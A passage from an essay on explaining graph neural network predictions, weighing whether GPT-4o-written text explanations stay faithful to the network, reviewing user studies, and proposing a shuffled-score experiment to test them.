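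This result suggests that chemists, who are experts too, may trust a neat functional group over three stray atoms even when the test results in the caption favour the stray atoms. But participants saw the faithfulness score, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can spot an unfaithful explanation without it.

In a stricter test, people try to predict the model's output. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) used this test with models that classify text. During training, participants could edit a text and watch the prediction and its explanation change. When they later predicted the output for new texts, they did only slightly better than guessing, and those who had seen explanations did no better than the others. This was true even for linear models, which are supposed to be easy to understand. In the study of cat and horse photographs by Alqaraawi and colleagues, importance maps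 helped only a little.

*Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) comes close to such a test for graphs. Participants saw a graph, its explanation subgraph and two versions with something removed, along with the network's predictions. They rated how well the subgraph reproduced the original prediction and how willing they would be to accept a prediction based on the subgraph alone. Because they were shown the predictions, participants could compare them without working out what the network would do.

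### When a story makes noise sound coherent

The main objection to written explanations is that a language model can write a fluent story about any set of nodes, including random ones. Three stray highlighted atoms in a drawing look odd, which might prompt someone to check them, but a paragraph that gives a reason for each atom hides the oddness.

Cedro and Martens reply that a drawing with feature scores forces readers to make up the story themselves. On this view, a language model given information about the data can write a better one. They also cite research showing that people understand and remember stories more easily than bare facts. But the same research shows that stories are more persuasive, which is an advantage only if the story is true.

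Their own example shows how a story can leave out or explain away awkward results. The network predicted a high salary for player 57, and GPT-4o's story stresses that he is a small forward. Power forward-centre had a slightly higher underlying score (0.615 against 0.599), but the story doesn't mention it. The story also highlights the player's heavily weighted link to player 62, who has a low salary, and presents it as a sign of strong social ties.

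Many of the reasons in the story don't come from the network. GPT-4o received the player's data, the importance scores and the prediction. GNNExplainer's scores show that the number of games played mattered, but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted salary, let alone why. GPT-4o added the explanation that playing many games signals competence. A newer language model might leave out fewer results, but it would still have to guess the reasons.

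Baghershahi and colleagues make a related argument against explanations that a language model writes only from the input and the prediction. If another model made the same predictions as the GNN for different reasons, the text would be the same, so it can't explain either model. When the language model is also given importance scores, as in Cedro and Martens's work, the nodes it mentions depend on the GNN, but the reasons it gives for their importance still don't.

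GSPELL tries to solve this by giving the language model the GNN's internal features, but its judgements are not always reliable. If they were right, removing the neighbours it considers unsupportive should barely lower the GNN's accuracy. On the citation network, removing them lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for removing the supportive neighbours. On WikiCS the figures were 4.7 and 4.2. Only on the Amazon products did removing the unsupportive neighbours do clearly less harm (3.0 compared with 8.2). The unsupportive group may have contained more nodes, which could explain part of the drop. Baghershahi and colleagues themselves warn that such explanations may be unfaithful and lead to too much trust.

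Text is safer when someone can test it against the network. Armgaan and colleagues' rules began as programs, so the researchers could apply them to new nodes and count how often they agreed with the GNN. They agreed 78% to 93% of the time across eight data sets. For the question-and-answer site, where the GNN predicts which users will stay active, one rule was that inactive users are mostly connected to other inactive users. This seemed wrong, because in the data they are mostly connected to active ones, yet the rules for this site agreed with the GNN 92% of the time. When the researchers looked at the GNN's predictions, they found that the rule had exposed a real fault in the network, which was wrongly classifying the active neighbours as inactive too.

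An experiment could decide between the objection and the reply, and it could adapt the design of *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023). Participants in that study predicted a model's output for a set of reviews, then predicted it again with explanations, and the researchers measured the improvement. For the chemist's case, participants would predict whether a GNN still labels a molecule toxic after a given change, such as replacing the chlorine with a methyl group. They would then answer again with either a drawing or a text.

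Half of the explanations should be real. For the other half, the researchers would shuffle the scores among the atoms and have the same language model write them up with the same instructions. The shuffled explanations would also show how much people improve just by answering a second time.

If real explanations improve predictions more as text than as drawings, Cedro and Martens are right that text fills useful gaps. The objection is also right if people trust the shuffled explanations more as text than as drawings. Both could be true. Text would then be useful for maps that have already passed the tests for noise and faithfulness, and risky for any others.

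The experiment would need more people than most of these surveys had. Detecting a rise from 55% to 65% correct takes about 370 answers per group, or 37 people making ten predictions each. Each group would actually need more than 37 people, because answers from the same person aren't independent.

Before sending colleagues a written explanation, the chemist can take a few minutes to shuffle the importance scores and have the language model explain the result. If the explanation of the shuffled scores is as convincing as the real one, the chemist should send the drawing with its caption and put into words only what the replacement tests have confirmed.
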